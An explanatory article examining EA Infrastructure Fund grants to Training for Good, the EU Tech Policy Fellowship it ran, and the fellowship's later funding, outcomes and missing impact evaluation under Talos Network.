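# EA Infrastructure Fund grants to Training for Good and the EU Tech Policy Fellowship

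## What are the EA Infrastructure Fund, Training for Good and the EU Tech Policy Fellowship?

Effective altruism (EA) is a research field and a community of people who look for the best ways to help others and try to act on what they find. Much of their money and working time goes to global poverty, farm animal welfare and threats to humanity's long-term future.

The EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) is one of four funds in EA Funds, which collects donations and distributes them as grants. The other three fund direct work on animal welfare, global health and the long-term future, while EAIF funds projects that support such work. According to EA Funds' *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund*, it aims to improve other projects' access to talent, capital and knowledge, on the theory that money spent there can multiply the effect of money spent elsewhere. It funds student groups, podcasts, donation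 websites, academic research and many one-off projects. *September-December 2021* (Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2022) lists 68 grants for those four months, from $750 for a rationality group in Chicago to $300,000 for Charity Entrepreneurship, a programme that trains people to found charities. EAIF expected to give more than $5 million in all of 2021. In 2024 it gave $1.4 million, according to *Marginal funding at EAIF* (Besceli, 2025).

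EAIF's scope overlaps with that of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which mostly funds work on risks from advanced AI and similar threats. According to the EA Infrastructure Fund's *May 2021* (2021), EAIF takes on such projects if the applicant chose to apply to it, if the work builds some kind of infrastructure, or if it spans several causes. Either fund could plausibly support a course that prepares graduates for jobs in AI policy.

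A small committee of fund managers, most of them part-time, makes the decisions. In spring 2021 its members were Buck Shlegeris, Max Daniel and Michelle Hutchinson, with Ben Kuhn as a guest and Jonas Vollmer as temporary chair. One manager investigates each application, and the managers then vote. *May-August 2021* (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which a guest manager who was working with an applicant on something else gathered the information but left the vote to his colleagues. The committee accepted 71% of the applications it seriously evaluated between May and August 2021, and 78.5% over the next four months.

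How much the public learns about a grant depends on when EAIF made it. The spring 2021 payout report gives paragraphs of reasoning on many grants, including the managers' doubts. The next report is shorter because, the managers wrote, long reports took time away from grantmaking. Daniel and colleagues expected their report to be the last in the familiar format. Grantees see what EAIF plans to publish about them, can ask for less detail, and can in some cases stay anonymous. Two recipients in late 2021 asked EAIF to leave their grants out of the report. The fund's page lists no payout report between the first quarter of 2022 and the second quarter of 2023. *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund March 2024* (Zhang, 2024) mentions a newly launched public database of grants. That database, EA Funds' *Grants Database*, now lists 1,591 grants from all four funds.

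EAIF's leadership has since changed. Employees of Open Philanthropy, the large US funder that later became the main backer of Training for Good's programmes, stepped down from leadership positions at EAIF to make EA funding less dependent on one source. In mid-2025 EA Funds merged into the Centre for Effective Altruism, and in 2026 its new director was looking for a full-time head of EAIF. The director admitted that some applicants had waited too long for decisions.

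### Founding and the seed grant

Training for Good (TFG) began as an idea from Charity Entrepreneurship, which researches gaps that a new charity could fill, then recruits founders and matches them to the ideas. For its 2021 round, it wanted someone to start an "EA training" organisation, and its *Top EA Meta Charity Ideas for the 2021 Incubation Program* (2021) sketches how this would work. The new charity would survey the EA movement for missing skills, then teach them in courses of a few weeks, two to four times a year, using existing material for about half the content. More than 2,000 people applied to the round, 27 finished the two months of training, and five charities came out of it.

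TFG's three founders met there. Jan-Willem van Putten had run EA Netherlands and worked as a management consultant. Cillian Crosson had taught in a primary school and trained volunteers for a student helpline. Steve Thompson, who joined half-time, had spent over ten years in corporate training. In TFG's launch announcement in autumn 2021, they argued that the charity was needed because the movement had more money than people able to use it well. Surveys counted over 6,000 committed effective altruists, many of whom could not find a useful job, while one estimate put the funds committed to long-term causes and building the movement at $46 billion.

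Charity Entrepreneurship gave TFG a seed grant of $175,000, the largest of the five it made that year. It is unclear whether any of this money came from EAIF. In *Presenting* (2021), Charity Entrepreneurship thanks EA Funds, Open Philanthropy and its own "seed network" of private donors together for the $537,000 that the five charities received, but it doesn't say which donors funded which charity.

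Other documents allow some of the matching. Open Philanthropy gave $247,500 in April 2021. Its *Charity Entrepreneurship — Development of New Animal Welfare Charities (2021)* (2021) shows that the grant was for new animal welfare charities, so the money presumably went towards that year's shrimp and hen charities. EAIF had given Charity Entrepreneurship $300,000 in December 2020. The EA Infrastructure Fund's *November 2020* (2020) describes this as support for the third cohort, which produced TFG, and as funding for the whole of 2021, but does not divide the sum between running the programme and seeding the charities. TFG attributed its $175,000 only to the seed network.

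No published evidence shows that EAIF money reached TFG through the seed grant, and the only statement about that grant suggests that other donors funded it. None of EAIF's three payout reports for 2021 lists a grant to TFG, and the $300,000 that Charity Entrepreneurship received late that year was for the 2022 round. EAIF did help pay for the programme in which the founders met. Separately, it made direct grants to TFG, including one of $593,334 and one of $114,411.

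Charity Entrepreneurship (2022) says in its accounts that a US charitable trust, Players Philanthropy Fund, held a bank account for each new project, which let the project receive and spend donations before it had registered as a charity. TFG's seed money therefore did not go straight into an account of its own. Charity Entrepreneurship also gave the founders weekly mentoring calls.

### A year of experiments

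The founders called their first twelve months an "exploration year" and said that what they learned would matter more than what they achieved. They scored more than 40 possible courses on weighted criteria. The heaviest was whether people could learn the skill (27%), and the lightest was whether anyone else was already teaching it (8%). They then roughly estimated the impact of the top ten and chose four pilots: salary negotiation for people who earn in order to donate, careers in the civil service, grantmaking, and a retreat to introduce senior executives to effective altruism. They put the chance of dropping at least one of these at about 65%. They would change course or close if, by September 2022, there were no signs of impact when participants were compared with similar people who had not taken part.

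TFG ended up running about seven programmes. The executives' retreat is not among those it later listed. The others on that list, apart from the EU fellowship, were these:

| Programme | What it offered | What TFG reported |
|---|---|---|
| Impactful Policy Careers | Career planning for policy work, first over two days and then over four weeks | Several moves into policy jobs, for which participants gave the course substantial credit |
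| Red Team Challenge | Small teams looking for flaws in important EA ideas | 35 participants in 10 teams, some of which published their critiques |
| Negotiating for Good | Salary negotiation for donors | 35 participants, whose confidence in their own skills rose from 2.3 to 3 out of 5 |
| Impact Grantmaking | Six weeks of training in giving grants | About 10 participants, in a pilot TFG judged "largely unsuccessful" |
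| Capacity Ventures | A three-day online bootcamp for would-be founders | About 10 participants, all former finalists for Charity Entrepreneurship's programme |
| Coaching | Subsidised professional coaching | 20 EA leaders and promising individuals |

In autumn 2022 Training for Good stopped all six, mainly, it said, because it had spread itself thinly and the EU fellowship looked far more valuable than anything else it had tried. The fellowship had placed six or seven people at European think tanks (Training for Good gives both numbers). It gave specific reasons against only two of the six. The grantmaking course had failed mostly because participants had no money to give away, so they could not practise. The salary negotiation course might even do harm, because a modest raise could persuade someone to stay in a job where they would never donate much, when they might have done more good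 by working on a problem directly or moving to a much better-paid field. The policy careers course continued under former trainees and interns.

None of this is a test of the programmes against each other. TFG had said it would compare participants with control groups, but its summary of the year doesn't mention any, and it did not expect to write up the lessons in detail. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Training for Good*, a profile of the charity, says only that TFG believed the old programmes were less promising than the new ones. The decision to drop the old programmes was a judgement by three people who had watched all seven closely. It may well have been right, but there is no way to check.

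### Why place people directly in jobs

TFG kept the EU fellowship, added a journalism programme, the Tarbell Fellowship, and announced that it would only run programmes that put people straight into the first stage of a career. It chose policy and journalism because it considered them potentially influential but hard to enter, and it looked for people who were in their first five years of work or changing profession. The two fellowships later moved to separate organisations.

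The argument for placements is that they skip most of the steps between a training course and a job. A course participant must finish the course, decide on a career, apply, get an interview and get the job, and may drop out at any point. Placements also show results sooner. TFG expected to see within about six months whether fellows were getting full-time offers, and to adjust the programme accordingly. The founders also thought placements suited them, because the work required finding good openings, persuading organisations to take people and choosing the right candidates, rather than deep knowledge of the profession.

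TFG also thought of the movement's people as a portfolio, with too many in some careers and too few in others. It saw value in spreading people out and seeing what happens, because each extra person on a crowded path adds less than the one before, nobody knows for certain which paths are best, and different paths suit different people.

The weak point is the speed of the feedback. A job offer is easy to observe, but it is little evidence of what the fellow would have done without the fellowship. A graduate hired by a Brussels think tank might have been hired anyway. TFG knew this, and proposed a measure that took a fellow's expected lifetime impact, subtracted what the fellow would have achieved otherwise, and adjusted for how much of the difference was due to TFG. That is the right quantity to estimate, but every term in it is a guess about a career that has barely begun.

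### The fellowship in 2022 and 2023

When Training for Good (TFG) announced the EU Tech Policy Fellowship in spring 2022, it was for EU citizens who wanted to work on AI and cybersecurity regulation, mostly recent graduates or students close to finishing. A technical background was helpful but not required. TFG reasoned that policy work in Brussels is hard to break into and that good candidates often do not apply because they lack contacts, confidence or practice at applications. Applicants filled in a form, completed a one- to two-hour test task, and had an interview with TFG and a possible host.

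It began with a remote reading group over the summer, with about four hours of reading and an hour of discussion a week. TFG's curriculum allows roughly 60 hours for the reading group and the Brussels training combined. AI governance makes up 60% of the curriculum, including discriminatory algorithms, recommender systems, the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks), military uses and the semiconductor market. A fifth covers how the EU works and uses the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, to show how a bill becomes law. The General Data Protection Regulation illustrates the "Brussels effect", in which EU rules shape practice elsewhere. The last fifth covers cybersecurity.

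The fellows then spent a week in Brussels attending workshops, guest lectures and networking events. TFG paid for their travel, food and accommodation. After that week, the fellows divided into two tracks.

In Track 1, the placement, fellows worked full-time at a host organisation, in person or remotely. They had their own tasks and joined team meetings. TFG proposed the matches and the hosts interviewed the candidates. For 2022, TFG named as hosts two think tanks, The Future Society and the Centre for European Policy Studies, and the NL AI Coalition in the Netherlands. For 2023 it also named the German Marshall Fund. Track 2 was for people who wanted to work inside the European Commission, in party politics or in similar jobs. It was much lighter, with a month of career workshops, CV feedback, interview practice and mentoring, and a stipend for that month.

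The 2023 edition, which Training for Good opened for applications in late 2022, kept this structure and made most of it longer.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | About 5 months, July to December | Up to 8 months, June to February |
| Reading group | 6 weeks | 6 or 7 weeks (TFG gives both), with a weekly guest lecture |
| Brussels training | One week | Two weeks, one before the reading group and one after |
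| Placement | About 3 months | About 5 months |
| Usual monthly stipend | €1,250–1,750 | €1,750–2,250 |
| Longest stipend, Track 1 | 4 months | 6 months |
| Longest stipend, Track 2 | 1 month | 1 month |
| Eligibility | EU citizens | EU citizens with at least a bachelor's degree |

At the top of the usual range, a fellow on a placement could receive €13,500 in 2023, up from €7,000 in 2022. Track 2 stayed at a month, so the vast majority of the extra money and time went to placements. In the first of the two Brussels weeks, fellows got to know the city's policy world and set their own goals. In the second, they drafted a policy proposal based on their summer reading.

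The fellowship's subject also narrowed, from AI and cybersecurity in 2022 to mainly AI in 2023. TFG became more specific about what fellows might do afterwards, such as working on the technical standards that would follow the AI Act, on its enforcement, or on international agreements over computing power and chip exports. Selection got tougher, with an extra round of tasks and a personality test. The description of the ideal candidate shifted its emphasis from excellent academic records to grit, ambition and the ability to cope with pressure.

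The funder changed too. TFG thanked the LTFF for supporting the 2022 fellowship and EAIF for supporting the 2023 one.

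## What did the fund pay for, and why?

EA Funds has disclosed three grants to TFG, worth $776,495 together. EAIF gave $707,745 of this and the LTFF gave the rest.

| Fund | Amount | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF | $68,750 | March 2022 | EU Tech Policy Fellowship for about ten trainees |
| EAIF | $593,334 | Late 2022 | A year's budget for 4.5 staff, plus stipends for trainees in AI governance and journalism |
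| EAIF | $114,411 | Late 2022 or early 2023 | Stipends for eight graduates at EU think tanks, and a retreat |

The details of the $593,334 grant come from a copy of EA Funds' grants database, not the original. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2023* (2023) lists the LTFF grant under van Putten's name, in a table that gives no reasons. EAIF probably gave TFG nothing significant before these grants. Its report on late 2021 left out two grants, but they were worth only $11,667 together, according to Daniel and colleagues.

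EAIF has explained the smaller of its two grants but not the larger. *June 2023* (Barnes and Zhang, 2023) covered the fund's grants from January 2022 to June 2023 but took its examples only from 2023, because the fund had become stricter and recent grants were a better guide to what it would now accept. This left out the $593,334 grant, which was more than five times the size of the one discussed.

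It is also unclear how TFG divided the larger sum. In late 2022 it expected to take up to ten journalism fellows, with stipends of $35,000 to $50,000 each. Ten stipends at the lowest rate would have cost $350,000, leaving about $243,000 for 4.5 salaries, other running costs and the policy fellows. TFG may have had other donors, or expected to fill fewer places. A budget that tight could explain why it asked separately for money for policy placements.

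### Eight placements and a retreat

Most of the $114,411 paid for stipends for eight graduates, and part of the rest paid for a retreat for all the fellows. The grant averaged about $14,300 per placement. If all eight graduates drew TFG's top stipend of $2,250 a month, stipends would have cost $72,000 for four months, $90,000 for five (the length TFG was advertising) or $108,000 for six. Five months of stipends would have left about $24,000 for the retreat and anything else, which fits the grant's stated purpose.

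The full cost of a fellow includes the salaries of the staff who selected the fellows, taught them, and persuaded think tanks to take them. Those salaries presumably came out of the $593,334. The $14,300 is closer to the cost of adding one more placement to a programme that already has staff. Talos Network, which now runs the fellowship, asks donors for €20,000 for a six-month placement.

The same payout report includes a $13,200 EAIF grant for an early-career professional to spend six months choosing between research, policy and entrepreneurship, and preparing applications. Max Daniel, who investigated the grant, liked the idea of paying for such breaks but warned that many people struggle without structure or anyone to answer to, and that learning on the job can be more efficient. By comparison, a TFG fellow got a desk at a think tank, assigned work and colleagues for about $1,000 more.

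### Hutchinson's reasons

Michelle Hutchinson investigated TFG's application. She argued first that think tanks and graduates are usually short of money, so it makes sense to pay stipends that let graduates try out policy work.

This is the most convincing part of Hutchinson's case, because it concerns what would have happened without the grant. The stipend created a position if the think tank had no budget for a junior researcher, but otherwise it mostly saved the think tank a salary. Hutchinson does not say which was more common among TFG's hosts.

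She had been more cautious about a similar subsidy a year earlier, when EAIF paid a developer $100,000 to give EA organisations six months of free technical help. She wrote that, in the long run, organisations should raise the money themselves and hire whoever suits them best. She backed the pilot because it would help the developer build a portfolio and get references. A placement does the same for a graduate, but her reasoning implies that think tanks that like their fellows should eventually pay for them.

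Her other reasons were that the first fellows seemed impressive, references for the individuals and the organisation were very positive, and she found TFG's plans and answers thorough and measured. The fund did not publish the references or name the people who gave them, so outsiders have to trust her reading of them.

The only number in her assessment is that three of the five people in the earlier cohort had permanent jobs in EU policy by the time TFG applied. She called this "some evidence" that the programme helps people find jobs and lets them test whether the work suits them. Those are separate goals, because someone who tries policy, dislikes it and leaves has learned something useful but counts as a failure in the job figures.

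The number is also hard to reconcile with TFG's own. In its announcement from late 2022, TFG reported 12 fellows:

- six were on four-month placements at think tanks
- four had received help applying to the European Commission and other organisations
- two were using what they had learned for other purposes

None of these groups has five members, and TFG's other count of placements, seven, doesn't match either. Hutchinson may have counted only fellows who had reached a certain stage, or one of the figures may be wrong.

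The percentage depends a good deal on which group is counted. Three out of five is 60%, three out of six or seven placements is 50% or 43%, and three out of 12 is 25%, if nobody else in the cohort had found a permanent policy job. Even if the cohort did have five members, three successes would be weak evidence of how later cohorts would do, because a standard 95% confidence interval for three in five runs from about 15% to 95%.

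The figure was also very early. The 2022 placements began in September and lasted three or four months, so if TFG applied around the end of the year, some fellows had barely finished. Three permanent jobs so soon is a good sign, though Hutchinson does not discuss what those people would have done without the fellowship.

### Brussels or Washington?

Hutchinson reports only one worry, that EU policy might matter less than US policy and the fellowship might encourage people who could work in the US to work in the EU instead. The fund managers disagreed about how serious this was. When they raised it with TFG, she found that TFG was thinking carefully about how to limit the harm, but she doesn't say what it proposed.

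The worry matters only if the fellowship attracts people with a realistic chance of working on US policy. The rule that fellows must be EU citizens kept out many of them, and both Training for Good's *Announcing the EU Tech Policy Fellowship* and the 2023 call pointed people interested in the US to a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy. The citizenship rule predates the $114,411 grant, so TFG did not introduce it to satisfy EAIF, but it still makes the worry less serious.

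It does not remove the problem entirely, because some EU citizens also hold US passports and others move to the US to study and then stay. One of the 12 fellows in 2022 was finishing a PhD at Stanford and was the sort of person the managers had in mind, although TFG says that this fellow carried on with the PhD. For most of the others, the alternative was probably another job in Europe. TFG does not say how many had a serious option in the US.

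The rule had become looser by 2024, when the EU Tech Policy Fellowship had only a "strong preference" for EU citizens and would make exceptions for people interested in careers in other influential regions, such as the UK and the US. Accepting people who want careers in the US makes the programme less open to the criticism that it draws people away from Washington.

Whether US policy matters more is harder to settle. The case for the US is strong, since most of the leading AI companies are there. Training for Good's *Apply now for the EU Tech Policy Fellowship 2023* describes EU policy as a potentially important way to influence AI that many people in AI safety were overlooking. EU policy can be important in this way even if the US matters more overall, because one extra person may achieve more where few others are working.

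Talos later made a bolder case while raising money for 2026. It argued that the EU is the first and largest jurisdiction to put comprehensive, binding rules for the most advanced AI into practice. It also said that companies were already changing their internal processes to comply, and that the AI Act was influencing laws in other countries and in some US states. If so, a person in Brussels can affect what American companies do. But Talos was asking for donations, and it didn't name the companies or the laws.

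According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. These duties cover uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, so the delay does not directly weaken Talos's argument, which is about the most advanced models. But it shows that EU rules can be delayed, and TFG had itself called enforcement a precondition for the Brussels effect. The delay also leaves more time for the work on technical standards that TFG had wanted its fellows to do.

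EAIF's later grants suggest that it didn't want everyone to go to the US. In September 2023, as Zhang, Parikh and colleagues record, it paid $8,000 for a career guide intended to keep talented non-Americans outside the US. Placements in Europe also look cheap. In March 2023 the LTFF gave one person $12,000 for two months' living costs while they waited to join a US think tank, not much less than EAIF paid for an entire placement in Europe. One case can't establish the usual price, but it suggests that an EU placement could do less good than an American one and still be reasonable value.

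### What the fund could afford

EAIF's finances changed sharply around the time it made these grants. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the effective altruism movement's biggest donors, collapsed in November 2022. EAIF grants soon became much harder to get.

| Period | Applications accepted, of those seriously evaluated | Amount approved |
|---|---|---|
| May to August 2021 | 71% | $1.7 million |
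| September to December 2021 | 78.5% | $2.4 million |
| 2022 | 51% | $11.3 million |
| January to early June 2023 | 43% | $2.1 million |
| Mid-June 2023 to March 2024 | 28% | $1.7 million |

In 2022, EAIF received 595 applications for a total of $77.8 million and approved 264. In the first five months of 2023, it received 280 applications for a total of $17.1 million and approved 83. The average approved grant fell from about $43,000 to about $25,000. Applicants also asked for less, about $61,000 on average, down from $131,000, so stricter decisions were not the only reason for the smaller totals.

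TFG's $593,334 grant was about 14 times the average EAIF grant in 2022 and made up 5% of the money EAIF approved that year. Its $114,411 grant was more than four times the average for early 2023.

The date of the $114,411 grant is uncertain, so it is unclear whether TFG got the money before or after the fund tightened its standards. Barnes and Zhang include it among their highlighted grants from 2023, but a copy of the database puts it in 2022. In a comment on their report, a reader counted it among the grants labelled either 2023 or "2022 Q4-2".

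The labels most likely refer to the round in which somebody applied, and the award could come later. Other grants fit this pattern. EAIF's $41,499 grant for an office in Norway is labelled as second quarter of 2023 in the copy, but Zhang and colleagues date the award to July. A $60,000 grant for educational materials has the same label but was awarded in August. TFG may therefore have applied for the $114,411 in late 2022 and received it in early 2023, when money was already short.

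The larger grant, of $593,334, probably came from an earlier round, since the biggest item on the reader's list is $126,000. TFG was already thanking EAIF for supporting the 2023 fellowship when it opened applications in November 2022. If the fund approved that year's budget before FTX collapsed, it used a much lower standard than it did a few months later. The grant may still have been good, but the fund's later strictness isn't evidence that it was.

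By the time Barnes and Zhang published their report, EAIF expected to forgo about $3.5 million of worthwhile grants over six months unless donations picked up. Open Philanthropy offered to add two dollars for every dollar that others gave, up to $3.5 million. The shortage had eased by the next payout report, when the fund had raised $3.2 million, including the matching money, and had about $2.3 million in reserve.

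Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues reported in 2021 that Open Philanthropy had given EAIF $500,000 and was considering a larger grant. An organisation funded by both could therefore end up with more of Open Philanthropy's money than Open Philanthropy had intended. To avoid this, EAIF adopted a tentative rule that, by default, it would not fund organisations that had a grant from Open Philanthropy and planned to ask for another. It would consider exceptions, for example for urgent requests of modest size or for work that the existing grant did not cover.

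The rule would not have stopped EAIF from funding TFG while Open Philanthropy was not supporting it. Open Philanthropy then gave TFG $461,069 for two cohorts and general costs through the two grants in *Training for Good operating costs and EU Tech Policy Fellowship*. If EAIF still applied its rule by then, TFG would have needed a special reason to return to EAIF for funding.

By spring 2024 EAIF was also moving away from projects focused on a single cause, and towards communities built around the general principles of effective altruism and research on how to choose between causes. A fund manager, replying to a comment under Zhang's report, described this mainly as a division of labour, since Open Philanthropy had far more money and was already funding work on particular causes. The change was gradual. The largest grant in that report, from June 2023, was $233,000 for career advice and community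 building among UK civil servants, which was similar to TFG's earlier policy careers course. But a fellowship devoted to AI policy no longer fit EAIF's priorities well, regardless of its results.

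## What became of the policy fellows?

The fellowship doubled in size soon after EAIF's grants. Training for Good's *Hiring a CEO and EU Tech Policy Lead*, from late 2023, announced two cohorts a year from 2024, with more than 30 fellows that year, and a new organisation, Talos Institute, to run the programme. By then, Open Philanthropy was Training for Good's main funder, and the fellowship had funding until about December 2024.

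Finding someone to lead the new organisation took longer. TFG offered €70,000 to €90,000 for an executive director, who might also expand into biosecurity placements or build a think tank with its own researchers. A year later Crosson was still interim director and wanted to leave to run Tarbell. In *Talos Network needs your support in 2025*, David Conrad, then the talent lead, described the search for a chief executive as a reason to donate, since a good candidate would want to see that the organisation had money. *David Conrad*, his profile on the networking site Happenstance, now gives his title as managing director.

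The fellowship and the organisation changed their names in the same period. Opportunities for Youth (2024), a website that advertises programmes to students, was calling the fellowship the Talos Fellowship by September 2024, and the organisation was asking for donations as Talos Network a few months later. The format has stayed much the same, though the online part now lasts eight weeks, the Brussels part one week and placements four to six months. Applications for one round closed in October 2025, according to the listing *Talos Fellowship*, and those for the next closed in April 2026.

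### Who pays for it now

Open Philanthropy's description of its $461,069 in grants uses the old names of the charity and the fellowship and gives the seven-month length that TFG was advertising in late 2023, so the money probably paid for the expansion in 2024. Talos's budget that year was over $1.5 million. It needed about $2.9 million for 2025 and had yet to raise most of it. Conrad asked for donations on Manifund, a website where donors can fund projects directly, but raised nothing. The fellowship continued anyway, presumably because its main funder kept paying.

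For 2026, Talos Network planned to spend €2.5 million. It expected about 80% of that from earlier donors and wanted the other €500,000 from new ones. Most of its money had always come from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and Talos argued that this limited where it could place people. European governments and think tanks can be wary of staff whose salaries come entirely from one American donor, and some have rules against such funding. Talos wanted the new money for placements in government. It said it was still testing whether the source of funding matters to these institutions, and did not know whether a government placement does more good than one at a think tank.

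The fellowship has since gained one new funder, the Future of Life Institute, whose *Talos Network* (2026), published in July, records a grant of $129,000. That is enough for about half a dozen placements, but it only partly solves the problem Talos described, because the institute is another American charity. Talos also lists the institute among the organisations that host fellows.

Talos also planned to start a Policy Leaders Programme in 2026 for people with at least ten years' experience. A 12-month senior placement costs donors €50,000, compared with €20,000 for a six-month junior placement, or about 25% more per month. Talos expects experienced people to lead teams and use their existing contacts, and says host organisations report a shortage of such people. It also says the idea is untested.

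### Fellows with names

Neither EAIF nor TFG has named the eight graduates whose placements the $114,411 was meant to fund. They were probably in the 2023 cohort, but it is uncertain how many were placed. In autumn 2023, Charity Entrepreneurship reported 13 think-tank placements so far. Six or seven of those were in 2022, which leaves six or seven for 2023, fewer than the eight planned. TFG may have placed someone later in the year or used part of the money for the following cohort.

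The same profile describes some fellows' early careers without naming them. Some were working at The Future Society, the Centre for European Policy Studies and the International Center for Future Generations, and others were advising members of the European Parliament on the AI Act. One had co-founded an AI think tank that worked with the UN, and had written a piece for *The Economist* with the AI researcher Gary Marcus. The fellowship was short and had ended only a year or so earlier, which makes that record impressive but also hard to credit mostly to the fellowship.

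More recent fellows are easier to trace, through the organisations that took them. Centre for Future Generations' *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows* introduces three people who joined the Brussels think tank together. Thomas van Damme went to its foresight team to work on AI scenarios. Jonathan Jacqueminet, with a background in economics and public policy, and Zoe Kratira, who trained in machine learning, went to its advanced AI team. Talos pays for all three. The think tank, then under an earlier name, already had a former fellow on its staff in 2023.

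Talos says that many hosts have taken fellows in every cohort since 2022 and regard the fellowship as their best way to recruit full-time staff. Both claims may be true, but a think tank can also value a free junior researcher it never intends to hire. Talos has not published the number of fellows whom hosts later hired with their own money, which would show how often hosts recruit this way.

The European Policy Centre's profile *Samuel Goodger* describes him as an AI policy fellow working on AI's implications for healthcare, education, skills and labour policy. He was previously a trainee at the European Parliament, where he co-wrote a paper on young carers, and an intern at a consultancy that monitors EU policy. His master's dissertation was on generative AI and the Italian labour market. Goodger was already heading for a career in European policy, and probably one that involved AI. Whether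 his placement counts as a success depends partly on how broadly one reads "advanced AI policy and safety", the category Talos uses in its results.

The clearest case of published work comes from a fellow who took part alongside his PhD. In *My Experience as a Talos Fellow*, Mason-Williams (2025) recalls being one of 20 people chosen from thousands of applicants for the spring 2025 cohort. He says the fellowship inspired him to write a paper, *Reproducibility: The New Frontier in AI Governance*, which he presented at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning. The paper argues that governments base AI rules on research that others often cannot reproduce, and recommends three practices from other sciences: registering experiments in advance, using proper significance tests and sample sizes, and publishing negative results. He now helps organise events for Talos alumni in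 London. His direct statement that the programme led to the paper is better evidence than a job title, although a workshop paper is still far from a change in policy.

### Fifty-eight out of 83

TFG forecast that it would move four to eight people into full-time AI governance jobs in Europe in 2023. It never reported whether it had. At the end of that year it said only that a "significant number" of about 30 fellows had moved into such jobs. Around the start of 2025 Conrad counted 66 graduates, many of them in what he called impactful roles.

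Talos Network reported the first full figure in late 2025. By its own count, 58 of its 83 alumni since 2022 (70%) had moved into "roles directly contributing to advanced AI policy and safety". It named some of the employers but did not say how many alumni worked at each. They included the EU AI Office (the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules for the most advanced models), the UK's AI Security Institute, the OECD and several national parliaments.

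It didn't define a qualifying role either. The 58 could include people on placements that Talos itself was paying for, people who had since left, and people who were already working on AI policy when they applied. Another fellowship might also count as a role. Chris Clay's dataset of more than 600 alumni of nine AI safety fellowships includes 62 from Talos, of whom 12 went on to another fellowship and 11 had done one beforehand. In total, 32% of the Talos group had done at least one other fellowship, compared with 21.5% across all nine. Clay also made quick estimates of how many alumni stayed in AI safety, but judged the profiles by eye without formally defining an AI safety job, so the dataset can't confirm Talos's 70%.

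The denominator is also slightly odd. The 66 graduates at the start of 2025 and the 20 fellows in the spring cohort make 86, but Talos mentions an alumni network of over 100 elsewhere in the same appeal. Talos may have left out people who had only just finished, which would be fair, or people it could not trace, which would make the result look better than it was. If none of the missing people had found a suitable job, the success rate would be 58 out of 100, or 58%.

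Even that would be a good rate for a programme of a few months, and it would beat Talos's own target. Conrad wrote that by 2030 Talos aimed to have more than 400 graduates and to have moved more than 200 of them, about half, into AI policy careers. Either Talos was being cautious, or it used a stricter test for the target than for the results.

### What employers said

Talos says that its success "has been independently validated" by a survey that ranked it second in the world as a source of AI policy talent. For that survey, *Survey results* (2025), the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours asked 38 leaders of AI safety organisations about hiring, including how people could best prepare for a job. It then listed, in order, the programmes that several of them had mentioned. BlueDot, which runs online courses on AI safety, came first, Talos second, and MATS, which pairs new researchers with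 experienced mentors, third.

Second place on that list is a compliment to Talos, especially from people who hire. But the question was about learning, not about where organisations find policy staff, and the list mixes policy programmes with technical ones. 80,000 Hours doesn't say how many times each programme was mentioned, and it doesn't describe the list as a ranking of the talent each one produces.

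Talos overlooked a more useful finding in the same survey. The leaders named four kinds of people who were hardest to find, including people with policy experience and European citizens who know about AI. The fellowship tries to produce these people. If employers cannot fill such jobs, a trained fellow is more likely to add to the number of people doing the work than to displace someone equally good. The leaders also thought one to three years of policy experience was plenty for an AI policy job, and a six-month placement is a decent start on that.

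### The promised evaluation

Training for Good planned to have an outside reviewer estimate the fellowship's counterfactual effect on fellows' careers in October 2023. It promised Charity Entrepreneurship that it would share the full review with donors and as much of it as possible with the public. In late 2023 it said that the evaluation was under way and that it expected to publish the results in early 2024. It also said that it had already decided to double the programme, before the evaluation was finished, because early signs were so good.

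The evaluation's results do not seem to have been published. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited the public evidence for 17 programmes and found that Talos had published no retrospective or impact report. The figure of 58 out of 83 appeared only in a request for donations. Talos doesn't mention the evaluation in its appeals, though a favourable result would have been its best argument for funding. Donors may have received the results privately, or the reviewer may never have finished.

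Talos is typical in this. None of the 17 programmes had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group, and only two gave the response rate for the surveys behind their results. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist with no stake in the programmes, pointed out that they all score applicants and reject most, so they already have a comparison group. Applicants who narrowly missed a place are probably about as able as those who narrowly got one. If those who got in are much more likely to be working on AI safety 18 months later, the programme is probably the reason. Programmes could look up most outcomes on LinkedIn, although they would need past applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data.

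Talos cohorts have about 20 people, so a single round has too few applicants near the cut-off to give a precise answer. Thomas-Walters would therefore rather pool several programmes. A rough comparison would still be cheap. One commenter suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to say what they are doing now. Paying 100 people would cost $5,000, about a quarter as much as one placement.

Ryan Kidd of MATS defended the current practice. He wrote that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results, and that he expected it had done the same for its other large grantees. He also doubted that outside evaluators would know enough about AI safety to do better. A member of Coefficient Giving's staff makes a related case in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, citing the funder's surveys and many conversations as signs that past programmes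 had large effects on people who now work in the field. This suggests that the main funder may have seen more than the public has. But people who now work in the field are the ones for whom things went well, and they may not know what they would have done otherwise.

### The other candidate

A reader of Talos's appeal noticed that its list of uncertainties left out the one that mattered most to them, "do Talos fellows do more to reduce AI x-risk than the counterfactual hire?" (X-risk is existential risk, the danger of human extinction or something comparably bad.) The appeal's section headed "The Counterfactual" is instead about what extra donations would pay for.

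It is harder to tell whether the fellowship helped AI policy than whether fellows would have found these jobs by themselves. Suppose a fellow gets a think tank job they would never have applied for without Talos. If the think tank would otherwise have hired someone just as good, the fellowship has changed the fellow's career but done little for AI policy. Thomas-Walters makes the same distinction and found no programme that had published evidence on whom employers would otherwise have hired.

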